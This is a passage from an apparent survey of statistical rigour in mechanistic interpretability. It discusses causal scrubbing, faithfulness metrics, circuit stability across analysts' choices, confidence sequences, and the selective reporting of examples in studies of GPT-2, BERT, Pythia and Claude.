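Few researchers adopted causal scrubbing. Buck Shlegeris, who worked on both the method and the IOI circuit, later gave several likely reasons in a comment on the post: that it is awkward to implement, that it makes explanations look bad, and that the field pays little attention to whether explanations are faithful. Redwood gave up interpretability research a few months after the post, partly because of these results. Shlegeris now thinks very faithful explanations are achievable only for toy models, and would judge methods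 by their performance on practical tasks. Another commenter listed further uses of causal scrubbing, including a test in which an explanation of modular arithmetic held up well.

This is perhaps the clearest case of a strict test changing what researchers chose to work on. Whether the test saved them from wasted effort or made them give up too soon depends partly on what the scores mean. One team member later regretted being confident about their meaning, "when actually I'm pretty confused about this". A score of 72% means an explanation is missing something, but it doesn't measure how important the missing part is.

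### Interchange interventions and unrestricted maps

In causal abstraction, researchers use interchange interventions to test whether a network follows a particular algorithm. Suppose a task compares two pairs of items, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm checks each pair separately, then compares the results. On an input where only the left pair matches, the answer is "no". The researcher then takes the activation that is supposed to record whether the left pair matches and replaces it with the activation from an input where the left pair doesn't match. According to the algorithm, neither pair now matches, so the answer should change to "yes". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer.

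Correctly predicting a specific answer is stronger evidence than observing a drop in performance. But the researcher has to decide which activations correspond to which variable. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that researchers who test the wrong match may miss a real structure. DAS helps by training a map that rewrites the activations in new coordinates, some of which represent the variable. The map is usually linear, which assumes that the network stores variables as directions.

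*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) removed that restriction and proved that, under certain assumptions, for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, some map will match the two. Two of the assumptions explain why. Each layer must preserve all the information about the input, so a complicated enough map can compute the algorithm's variable from the activations even if the network never does. Each layer must also have, for every possible answer, some activation that leads to it, so the map can turn the swapped variable into an activation that gives the desired result. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. The nonlinear probe on Othello-GPT may have been a milder case of this problem.

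The experiments went further than the theorem, because some of the networks couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and an algorithm for the IOI task that checks the order of the names. With nonlinear maps, they reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights. They also matched the algorithm to trained versions of the two smallest models, which never learned the task. With linear maps, accuracy roughly tracked the largest model's own performance as it trained and was nearly perfect only at the end of training.

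A perfect map may exist but be hard to find. In the task with two pairs, one of the algorithms copied the first item and worked out the answer from that copy. Accuracy for this algorithm stayed near 50% even with nonlinear maps, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of the maps they trained. In another IOI experiment, a map they trained on one set of names had low accuracy on different names. Testing on held-out names is therefore a useful check, as is training the same kind of map on a random network.

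Linear maps avoid the problem the theorem describes, but they don't guarantee a sound result. The misleading direction in GPT-2's MLP was linear too. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when researchers have independent reason to think the network stores the relevant features linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to trade the map's accuracy against its complexity, and they have no agreed way to do so.

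### Calls to state causal assumptions

All these tests depend on assumptions that papers often don't state. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to specify the quantity they are estimating, the interventions they consider, and which explanations their evidence can't tell apart. They illustrate the last point with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet will reveal the difference. Similarly, two explanations of a network may predict the same result for every ablation a researcher tries, but different results for another intervention.

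Joshi and colleagues also distinguish claims about average effects from claims about single cases. Ablating a circuit may make refusals less frequent over a set of prompts, but this doesn't show which change would have made the model refuse a particular harmful request it answered. They say claims about single cases remain largely unverifiable without controlled data.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose a publication rule that a paper's abstract should say whether its claim is causal and, if so, name the strategy that supports it. The main text should list the assumptions in a numbered section, say how each could be tested or what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if it failed. For the IOI circuit, the assumptions would include that the circuit contains every route the model uses for the task, that patching doesn't activate a parallel route, and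 that the logit difference captures the behaviour. Listing these assumptions takes little work, but testing the first two could take many more experiments.

Lin and Liu audited two sets of papers to show that the rule is needed. In the first audit, one coder examined 10 papers, including their main text. None had a section on these assumptions, although six partially discussed them. The coder judged that eight of the 10 used a score such as faithfulness as a full or partial substitute for an argument that the evidence supported the causal claim. In the second audit, two coders classified 30 papers and also recorded no such section.

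The second audit is much weaker than the figure of zero out of 30 suggests. The coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, and an abstract can't show whether the main text has a section on assumptions. Lin and Liu disclose this limit but still call the result robust. The number of papers in which a score replaced an argument was 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements. The coders' agreement on how far papers disclosed their assumptions was only 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

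Some judgements in the smaller audit are also debatable. Lin and Liu found no test in the IOI paper that could have counted against its assumptions, although the paper's circuit partly failed a completeness test run by Wang and colleagues. They also say that the paper patched 10 heads, although the circuit has 26. The audit is reasonable evidence that dedicated sections are rare, but it doesn't do much to show that researchers ignore the problem.

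Lin and Liu respond to the objection that formal disclosure of assumptions is premature in such a young field. They say they don't require any particular theory of causation, only a statement of what the researchers' own interventions already assume. They concede that disclosure sections could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions from perfunctory ones. They also provide templates for researchers to copy into their papers, which may make it harder for reviewers to tell the difference.

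## Measuring uncertainty and the effect of analysts' choices

Even a sound causal test sometimes gives a positive result by luck, and researchers who scan a whole network run many tests. Suppose someone ablates each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads in turn and keeps every head whose effect has a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the head does nothing. If none of the heads matters, the expected number that pass anyway is

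$$144 \times 0.05 = 7.2$$

Seven heads are enough for a respectable-looking circuit, and an imaginative researcher could probably think of a role for each of them.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives $0.05/144 \approx 0.00035$. The chance of even one false positive is then at most 5%, whether or not the heads behave independently. However, the researcher will miss more weak but real effects. The correction takes one line of code, so there is little reason to leave it out of a confirmatory test, but it solves only a small part of the problem.

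### Four ways an explanation can fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four failures that researchers often lump together as "fragility". The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample of prompts, the random seed or the settings, or the researcher ran many tests without a correction | Another hundred prompts would have produced a different set of heads |
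| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | The behaviour involves most of the network, so no small circuit reproduces it |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two circuits with different heads pass every test |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The researcher measures one thing and makes a claim about another | A probe can read a name from a layer, and the paper reports that the layer computes it |

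The Bonferroni correction deals with only part of estimation error. It limits how often chance produces a positive result within one analysis, but the researcher still doesn't know how much the answer would change with other prompts or another kind of ablation. More data would help reduce that uncertainty, but wouldn't help with the other three failures.

The researchers consider non-identifiability the deepest of the four, and trace it to two causes. Probes and sparse autoencoders often have too much freedom, so many of them fit the same activations. The remedy is to allow fewer kinds of explanation. With causal methods, the cause is that a network may contain several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour, and separating them takes more varied interventions. Preferring simple explanations helps only sometimes, since many incompatible circuits can remain after a researcher has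 selected for faithfulness and small size.

The best evidence comes from networks small enough to search completely. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* used networks trained on simple logical functions, such as "exactly one of these two inputs is true". A network could compute this as "either, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both give the same answers through different intermediate steps. According to the summary in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), the study tried finding a circuit and then interpreting it, and also tried proposing an algorithm and then looking for it in the network. Both strategies produced many valid explanations, including several algorithms that matched the same network under causal tests. The number of explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network. Language models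 are too large to search completely, so it is unclear how far the result applies to them.

### What a faithfulness score depends on

Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit reproduced 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) recalculated this score while changing details of the method. The score rose when they ablated individual connections between components (edges) instead of whole heads. It fell when they replaced ablated activations with those from single prompts instead of the averages Wang and colleagues used, or when they did not distinguish between token positions. The version closest to the circuit Wang and colleagues described, with specific edges and positions, had a median score well over 100%, meaning that on a typical prompt it favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model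 did.

The percentage of the model's logit difference that a circuit recovers also depends on whether the researcher averages across prompts before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (75% + 200%)/2, or 137.5%. Some of the real prompts gave scores in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the model's own logit difference was close to zero. The circuit matched the model fairly well on average but poorly on many individual prompts.

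Miller and colleagues also compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same, so readers can't rank circuits by their published scores. They argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the question being asked. Their example is a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only one piece of useful information, each token's position, which is the same for every input. Replacing the edge's activation with one from another input preserves this information, while replacing it with zero destroys it, so the edge belongs to the circuit only under zero ablation. An earlier study had used the zero-ablation circuit as the right answer when scoring three automatic search methods that relied on resampling, and all three seemed to make mistakes. All three scored perfectly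 when they were compared with the resampling circuit and two of them were adapted to work on edges.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the single score with several statistical tests. Three of them describe an ideal circuit:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half of the prompts (between 40% and 60% in the study).
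- Independence: after the circuit's removal, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's performance.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from an irrelevant path, which the researchers add at random for comparison. They apply a Bonferroni correction because they test many edges.

Two circuits in compiled transformers, where the correct circuits were known, passed all three tests. None of the four circuits that researchers had discovered in trained transformers did. A circuit for repeating earlier text passed the tests for independence and minimality, and one for completing Python documentation passed only the test for minimality. The IOI circuit and a circuit for choosing a year later than the one in the prompt failed all three. Shi and colleagues could delete about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges, and about half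 of the year circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness.

Passing these tests can be weaker evidence than it seems. A circuit fails the equivalence and independence tests only if there is enough evidence against it, so a small sample makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often bad circuits pass. The equivalence test also counts only whether the circuit or the full model does better on each prompt, not by how much. A circuit that scored far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest would pass, while one that did slightly worse on every prompt would fail.

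Shi and colleagues also ran easier tests that compared the IOI circuit with random circuits. The IOI circuit was more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits, even when these contained 90% of the model's edges, so it is not an arbitrary set of parts. However, when activations from altered prompts replaced the removed ones, removing the IOI circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This is a good reason not to judge a circuit only by how much damage its removal does.

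### Whether a second analysis finds the same circuit

All these tests start from a circuit that somebody has already found. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) asked whether the same search would find it again. They studied automatic search methods on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using three tasks, including IOI. In one experiment they bootstrapped the original dataset, drawing prompts from it with replacement to create 100 new datasets, and searched for a circuit with each. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

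The average overlap was 0.56 with bootstrapping, 0.79 with fresh datasets from the same kind of source, and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts. The gap between the first two is a little odd, because bootstrapping is meant to imitate collecting fresh data. Méloux and colleagues take it as a sign that the general mechanism is more stable than the particular edges.

The instability starts with individual edges. Even when the researchers measured each edge's effect exactly, its standard deviation across prompts was often about half its mean. With a fast gradient-based approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Search methods average these noisy scores and apply a cutoff, so a small change in the data can add an edge to the circuit or remove it.

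Méloux and colleagues point out that unstable results are consistent with non-identifiability but don't prove it, since some of the variation may be noise that more data or a better approximation would remove. Many of their circuits were also poor explanations, so the differences among them are weak evidence that several good explanations exist. On average, the bootstrapped circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of inputs. When the researchers varied the search settings for IOI on the chat version of Llama, the circuits had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the model at least 69% of the time.

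They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets. This threshold would be strict for small circuits. Two six-edge circuits that differ in only one edge share five of their seven distinct edges, an overlap of 0.71.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied many of an analyst's choices together. The study starts from the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems work. A circuit would be useful in such a document only if a second competent analyst, with the same model and software, would report something compatible. Mahale preregistered the plan and drafted an abstract for each possible outcome.

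The analysis varied seven choices: the search objective, the ablation, the corrupted prompts, the metric, the size threshold, the prompt wording and the random seed, which determined the sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. Mahale planned 18,480 combinations of these options ("specifications") for GPT-2 small on the IOI task. Every run with one of the seven search objectives crashed, and Mahale did not fix the fault because the software was part of what the study was testing. That left 15,840 specifications, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. In the other 8,279, no circuit met the threshold rule. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement about where the behaviour mainly occurs (early, middle or late layers) and how many components it involves (sparse, moderate or distributed).

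Two specifications chosen at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time (95% interval: 72.5% to 73.8%). The preregistered threshold for calling the statements unstable was 20%. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the specifications, and "late layers, sparse" came from 28.5%. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges. Fixing the metric, the most influential of the seven choices, only lowered the disagreement rate to 59.4%.

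Much of this variation comes from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 of the 32,491 edges. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the statements differed in 27.5% of pairs, or 27.1% when the statements left out the number of components. Random circuits of matching sizes differed in 42.3% of pairs, so the discovered circuits were more stable than random ones. Without the control for size, the random circuits had looked more stable, at 67.7%, because a large random circuit touches every component in the model and so always produces the same statement.

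The breakdown by size shows how uneven the result is:

| Edges in the circuit | Number of circuits | Pairs that differ, discovered | Pairs that differ, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45.4% | 73.3% |
| 100 | 242 | 57.9% | 65.8% |
| 500 | 236 | 42.6% | 14.2% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57.1% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

Circuits with 10 edges make up about 53% of the same-size pairs, and circuits with 10,000 edges make up about 36%. The 27.5% figure is therefore mostly an average of the values for these two sizes, 45.4% and zero. The discovered circuits were more stable than random ones at every size up to 200 edges, but less stable between 500 and 2,000 edges.

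The smallest circuits were also right on only about 51% of examples, which is close to guessing if the task is to choose between two names. A careful analyst would be unlikely to submit one of these to a regulator, but Mahale's calculation gives every specification equal weight. The threshold rule also skewed the sample, so that one of the four metrics accounts for 52% of the surviving specifications instead of the planned 25%. The 73.2% therefore describes this set of specifications and shouldn't be read as the chance that two real researchers would disagree.

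The study covers one model and one task, and Mahale says the conclusion has not been tested at a larger scale. Mahale had a preregistered plan for a smaller replication on Pythia-160m but had not yet run it when the paper appeared.

### Different circuits with the same function

Two circuits can share few edges and still do the same thing. Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence of random words, then the start of the same sequence again, and must predict the next word. They changed only how common the words were. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using three separate data samples for each of four word-frequency bands and a mixed condition. The average overlap between circuits was about 0.8 in the smallest model and below 0.4 in the largest. Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands,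 so a researcher could easily have concluded that the models handle rare and common words differently.

To check whether the circuits computed different things, Makou and colleagues added the edges that the search had selected for only one band to the edges that all conditions shared. The added edges improved accuracy on the other bands 81–97% as much as on their own. In the four larger models, when the researchers replaced the activations for one prompt with those for a prompt from another band, the output followed the replacement at least 94% of the time. They found no reliable evidence that the different-looking circuits computed different things, and they call this mismatch "phantom specialization".

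A failure to find differences is convincing only if the method could have found them. The researchers therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token determined whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the two rules depended on different components. The same search and transfer tests detected the difference in all six, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

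A shorter replication on subject–verb agreement also found different circuits that mostly worked on each other's prompts. The study did not look for specialisation at particular token positions or among features within a component, so the models may still treat rare words differently at those levels.

Mahale anticipated this objection. If the IOI circuits were interchangeable, they should get the same prompts right and wrong. They agreed on 60% of prompts, but their agreement beyond chance was only 0.015 on a scale where 1 is perfect. However, two circuits that are both close to guessing will seldom agree beyond chance, which weakens this reply. Makou and colleagues' agreement figures, 78–93% for the larger models, have a similar problem, because two circuits that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of prompts even if their mistakes were unrelated. The transfer and replacement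 experiments are much better evidence.

Differences in method help reconcile the two studies. Makou and colleagues kept the search method fixed, and their circuits from the larger models retained at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Mahale varied the method and included many circuits that barely worked. What counts as instability also depends on the claim. If a paper reports that a model copies by matching earlier text, low overlap between circuits does little to undermine the claim, and researchers should run each circuit on the other's prompts. If the paper reports that the behaviour takes place in early layers, finding a circuit in late layers that works equally well directly undermines the claim.

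Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the edges that appear in most runs, which raised accuracy by about five percentage points in their study. However, repeating the search takes a lot of computing time. Their full set of extractions took about 736 hours on a single AI chip.

### Checking results while an experiment runs

Researchers often check their results after, say, 100 interventions and again after 500, and stop once the answer seems clear. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is designed for a number of interventions fixed in advance. If researchers check repeatedly and stop at a favourable moment, the chance that the interval misses the true value can be much higher than 5%. Anytime-valid methods instead produce a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. Researchers can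 therefore check their results as often as they like and still rely on the interval when they stop.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, applies these methods to tests that intervene on a network. The simplest version works for any score between 0 and 1. After $n$ interventions, the interval extends on either side of the average by

$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

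With $\delta = 0.05$, this divides the permitted 5% chance of error among all possible sample sizes, with about 3 percentage points going to the first look, 0.8 to the second, and so on. Being able to stop at any time more than doubles the width of the interval. After 1,000 interventions the interval is ±0.095, compared with ±0.043 from the corresponding formula for a sample size fixed in advance.

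A better version uses an imaginary gambler who bets against a proposed value of the average. If the value is right, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20. The researcher can therefore reject any value against which the gambler reaches that multiple. When scores vary little, rejecting a wrong value takes fewer samples. In a test of a 13-head IOI circuit, the betting method needed 102 samples to establish that patching restored at least 90% of the model's behaviour on average, while the simpler formula needed 1,875.

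Researchers may also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to expose failures, provided they give those results less weight. If they sample one kind of intervention three times as often as originally planned, each of those results counts for a third as much. Asiaee found that this helps uncover failures but can make it slower to confirm a good explanation. In one test on a network that recognises handwritten digits, it raised the number of samples needed from 64 to 131.

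These methods keep exploratory results reliable only while the claim stays the same. A researcher who scans all 144 heads and reports the best one still needs a correction such as Bonferroni's, and a new metric or hypothesis still needs new data. The result also depends on which interventions the claim covers. In the digit network, one simplified version agreed with the original on 99% of tests when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but on only 69% when the chance was 50%.

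A narrow interval also doesn't show that the circuit is the right one. Asiaee also tested a circuit with only three heads, and it passed the 90% mark after 110 samples, almost as quickly as the 13-head circuit. The score counts any recovery above 100% as 100%, so it hides the overshooting that worried Miller and colleagues.

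## Choosing examples and reporting how often a method works

A confidence interval describes the cases that researchers tested, but papers often show only some of those cases, such as the sentences that activate a neuron most strongly, the prompts on which a tracing method worked, or the features that were easy to name. Even if every example is genuine, the selection can mislead readers about what the network does or how often the method succeeds.

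### The sentences that activate a neuron most

To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers often run a large collection of text through the network and read the passages that activate the neuron most strongly. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this for BERT's last layer with 624,712 sentences from four datasets: questions from Quora, two collections from Wikipedia, and online novels. In the Quora dataset, the top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia collections, they described events and began with a date. In the novels, they described people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. A researcher who used only one of these datasets would have had a convincing account of the neuron, but a different account depending on the dataset.

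To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for patterns in each set of ten sentences. Twenty-five sets held the top sentences for randomly selected neurons, 33 held those for random directions in BERT's activations, and 29 held sentences drawn at random. The annotators did not know whether a set contained top sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions, and 14% of the random sets. Across the four datasets, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

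The sentences that most strongly activated a random direction in BERT looked as meaningful as those that most strongly activated a neuron. Because a random direction has no special role in the model, a coherent set of top examples is weak evidence that a neuron has a particular job.

Bolukbasi and colleagues offer several reasons for the illusion. Sentences on the same subject lie close together in BERT's activations, so the neighbours of the most extreme sentence in any direction tend to rank high too. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the neighbours change with the dataset. Some annotators were also much more inclined than others to see patterns. One found 1.6 per set, and another found 0.56.

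Some of the structure did hold up across datasets. The researchers sorted each dataset into five groups by activation and checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Within a single dataset, 23–30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% showed one in all four datasets, but that is still far more than chance would produce across four datasets. BERT seems to have some directions with a stable meaning, but listing the top-activating sentences is a poor way to find them. The researchers advise testing an interpretation on several datasets, which takes little extra work.

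### Explanations that score well

In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write explanations for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then used each explanation to predict the neuron's activations, and the explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. About 1,700 explanations, or 0.6%, scored at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested a random 300 of these.

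Even for the best 0.6% of explanations, precision (the share of phrases fitting the explanation that activated the neuron) averaged 0.64. For example, a neuron that supposedly responded to four-digit years was active on "1959" but not on "2003". Recall (the share of phrases activating the neuron that fitted the explanation) averaged 0.50. The explanations did contain real information, since they scored 0.56 on a measure that combines precision and recall, while the same explanations paired with random neurons scored zero.

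An explanation can do badly on these measures and still get a high score because of how OpenAI chose the test passages. Each score used ten passages: five that activated the neuron strongly and five random ones. Suppose the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001", but the neuron responds only to 2000. The top passages all contain "2000", so they can't reveal the mistake. If 1% of ordinary passages mention 2001, the chance that at least one of the five random passages does so is

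$$1 - 0.99^5 \approx 0.049$$

This explanation could therefore get a perfect score about 95% of the time, although its precision is only 0.5 if the test covers both years equally. To catch the error, researchers have to look for passages where the explanation predicts activity, as Huang and colleagues did.

Within the sample, the GPT-4 score had a correlation of −0.1 with the combined measure. All 300 explanations had scores of 0.8 or more, and correlations within such a narrow range are often weak, so the score may still be useful for telling good explanations from terrible ones.

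Huang and colleagues also tested whether the explanations identified neurons that affect the model's output, using tasks such as completing "The year after 2000 is". They selected groups of neurons whose explanations mentioned the relevant concept and replaced their activations with those from another prompt, which is called an interchange intervention. On most tasks, these groups did about as well as random groups of the same size, except for number concepts. Groups selected by measuring which neurons responded to the relevant words did much better, so there were better neurons to find and the explanations mostly failed to identify them. The researchers also found no single neuron that changed the model's answer, which is less surprising because networks tend to spread information across many neurons.

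Features from sparse autoencoders need the same checks, and automated scores for them can be high even on random networks. Lan and colleagues recommend measuring recall in particular, because a feature that appears to represent a concept may not fire on some instances of it. One cause is absorption, in which a more specific feature fires instead on some of those instances.

### Averages that hide reversals

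A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Steering can have a striking effect, as Anthropic showed with Golden Gate Claude, a public demonstration in which its chatbot fixated on the Golden Gate Bridge. But one demonstration can't show how reliable the technique is. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured reliability in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, using 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions and two chat models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat.

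For each dataset, they took the activations for the answer that shows the target behaviour, $a_i^+$, and for the answer that doesn't, $a_i^-$, and averaged the difference:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_i^+ - a_i^-\right)$$

They then added $\lambda v$ to the activations on new questions, with $\lambda$ between −1.5 and 1.5, and measured how the logit difference between the two answers changed with $\lambda$. The slope is the steerability, which is negative when the vector pushes the model away from the target behaviour instead of towards it.

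Steerability varied widely within every dataset. In several datasets it was negative for almost half of the inputs, meaning that steering had the opposite of the intended effect. An average can hide this. If half the inputs have a steerability of 3 and the other half −1, the average is 1, which looks like a modest but dependable effect.

Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. The researchers had randomised whether the target answer was labelled A or B, but vectors still worked better when it had one particular letter, and which letter that was differed between datasets. These biases explained a large share of the variation in some datasets, but most of it remained unexplained in others. A vector named after a behaviour may therefore partly encode something else.

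The count of reversed inputs includes those with a slope only slightly below zero, and a change in the logits of "A" and "B" is weak evidence of how often steering would spoil a free-form answer. When Tan and colleagues changed the system or user prompt, vectors that had worked well usually kept working, but for several concepts they didn't. Researchers can't yet predict which behaviours will be steerable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists doing so from a description of the behaviour as a long-term aspiration.

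 lists predicting this from a description of the behaviour as a long-term aspiration.

### "About a quarter of the prompts"

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to a sparse autoencoder, to stand in for the model's MLPs using 30 million features that are easier to interpret. They used it to draw attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another and the next token on a single prompt. For "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph ran from Dallas through Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

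The paper says near the start that the graphs gave "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". It calls its examples "success cases" and "undoubtedly a biased sample". It also lists cases where the method tends to fail, including prompts longer than about a hundred tokens, long chains of internal reasoning, obscure names, and questions about why the model did not do something. The researchers named and grouped the features before measuring what interventions did, and tried to run their validation experiments only after choosing the cases. They acknowledge that they did not preregister hypotheses or make a blinded comparison.

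These disclosures are useful, but the paper's statement of the success rate doesn't include how many prompts the researchers tried, how they picked them, or what they counted as satisfying. If they mostly tried prompts that looked promising, the rate on ordinary prompts could be much lower.

The missing number matters because a method that works 25% of the time will produce about five clean cases in 20 attempts. A paper that displays five successes looks the same however many attempts were behind them:

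| Attempts behind five successes | Observed success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 48% to 100% |
| 20 | 25% | 9% to 49% |
| 100 | 5% | 2% to 11% |

The intervals use the Clopper–Pearson method, which works directly from the probability of each number of successes. They assume that the attempts are independent and randomly sampled from the prompts the claim is about. Even with 20 random attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 50%. With 50 successes in 200 attempts, the interval would narrow to 19–32%.

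### Denominators in later studies

In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku was given a first line ending in "grab it", and its features for the rhyming words "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it wrote the second line. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in about half of the poems they investigated. The figure that shows steering working only at the line break comes from a single poem.

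Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, points out that the original study also separately tested a random sample of 25 poems, in which injecting a planned word made the line end with it 70% of the time. If each poem counted once, the 95% interval would be roughly 50–84%. This test is much better evidence of how often the intervention works than the more memorable figure is.

Jacopin then tried the steering experiment on seven combinations of small open models and transcoders, and reported all seven outcomes and the sample size of each experiment. In every combination the intervention worked at only one position, which was at or next to the end of the prompt rather than at the line break. The injected word became likely enough to change the generated text in only two combinations. In both, the effect appeared at the final token on all four prompts tested, a success rate for which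 Jacopin gives an interval of 40–100%. The models were far smaller than Claude, and Jacopin had to find features by a different method, so the study limits how far the original result generalises but does not refute it.

Two other studies of rhyme also let readers see what went into the results. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used 1,200 couplets and reported results for the smaller Qwen and Llama models, whose confidence intervals included zero, as well as for the largest ones, which showed a clear effect. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) states that it traced only couplets the model had completed with a rhyme. This rule is sensible for studying how a model produces rhymes, but it means the results describe only successful couplets. Smaller models may also rhyme less often, so comparisons between models may rest on different sets of couplets.

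In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that tested steering vectors, give the fullest account of how often a method works. They wanted to explain why models make mistakes on standard benchmarks. Their method needs a clear first wrong token and an alternative token that would have corrected the model's response, and many failures have no such pair.

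| Benchmark | Failures collected | Share usable |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 (tasks for AI agents) | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH (mathematics) | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus (programming) | 270 | 19.6% |

That comes to about 196 usable cases out of 926, or 21%. The researchers sorted these by whether a map of the influential input tokens revealed the problem, an attribution graph was needed, or neither helped. On three benchmarks the map was enough in most usable cases, but on MATH a substantial fraction stayed unexplained. Readers need to know both the share of failures that were usable and the share of usable cases that the method explained, because a method that explained 80% of usable cases would still explain only about 17% of all failures. The abstract of *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* gives neither rate and says only that the method is informative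 in "some failure cases".

### When one example is enough

A single well-tested case can prove that a mechanism exists, however the researchers found it. Lindsey and colleagues defend their case studies as "existence proofs". They compare their method to a microscope, whose value depends on the discoveries it makes possible. Someone who sees a cell for the first time doesn't need to report how many slides were blurred. Requiring a random sample at that stage could also push researchers to study easy behaviours instead of interesting ones.

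This argument holds for existence claims, but only if the evidence for the chosen case is strong. Trying many prompts produces some false positives, just as ablating every attention head does, so the number of attempts still matters. The Dallas example is unlikely to be a false positive, because replacing Texas with California is very unlikely to produce "Sacramento" by chance. A vague pattern in a set of top sentences is weaker evidence, because annotators agreed on a pattern in 14% of random sets.

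An existence proof also doesn't show how often a mechanism occurs. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* says in its limitations section that its results concern specific examples only, yet its introduction says that Claude 3.5 Haiku "routinely" uses several reasoning steps internally. The case studies can't show that this is routine without a sample of ordinary prompts.

### What to report

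A paper that displays selected examples can give readers most of what they need in a short paragraph or table:

- The number of prompts, neurons or features the researchers tried, including those they abandoned.
- The rule for choosing what to display, and whether they fixed it before or after seeing the results.
- Results on a random sample, with a confidence interval and the spread across inputs as well as the average.
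- The failures, sorted by kind where possible, and what counted as a success.
- Examples from the whole range of a feature's activation, including weak activations and inputs that should activate it but don't.

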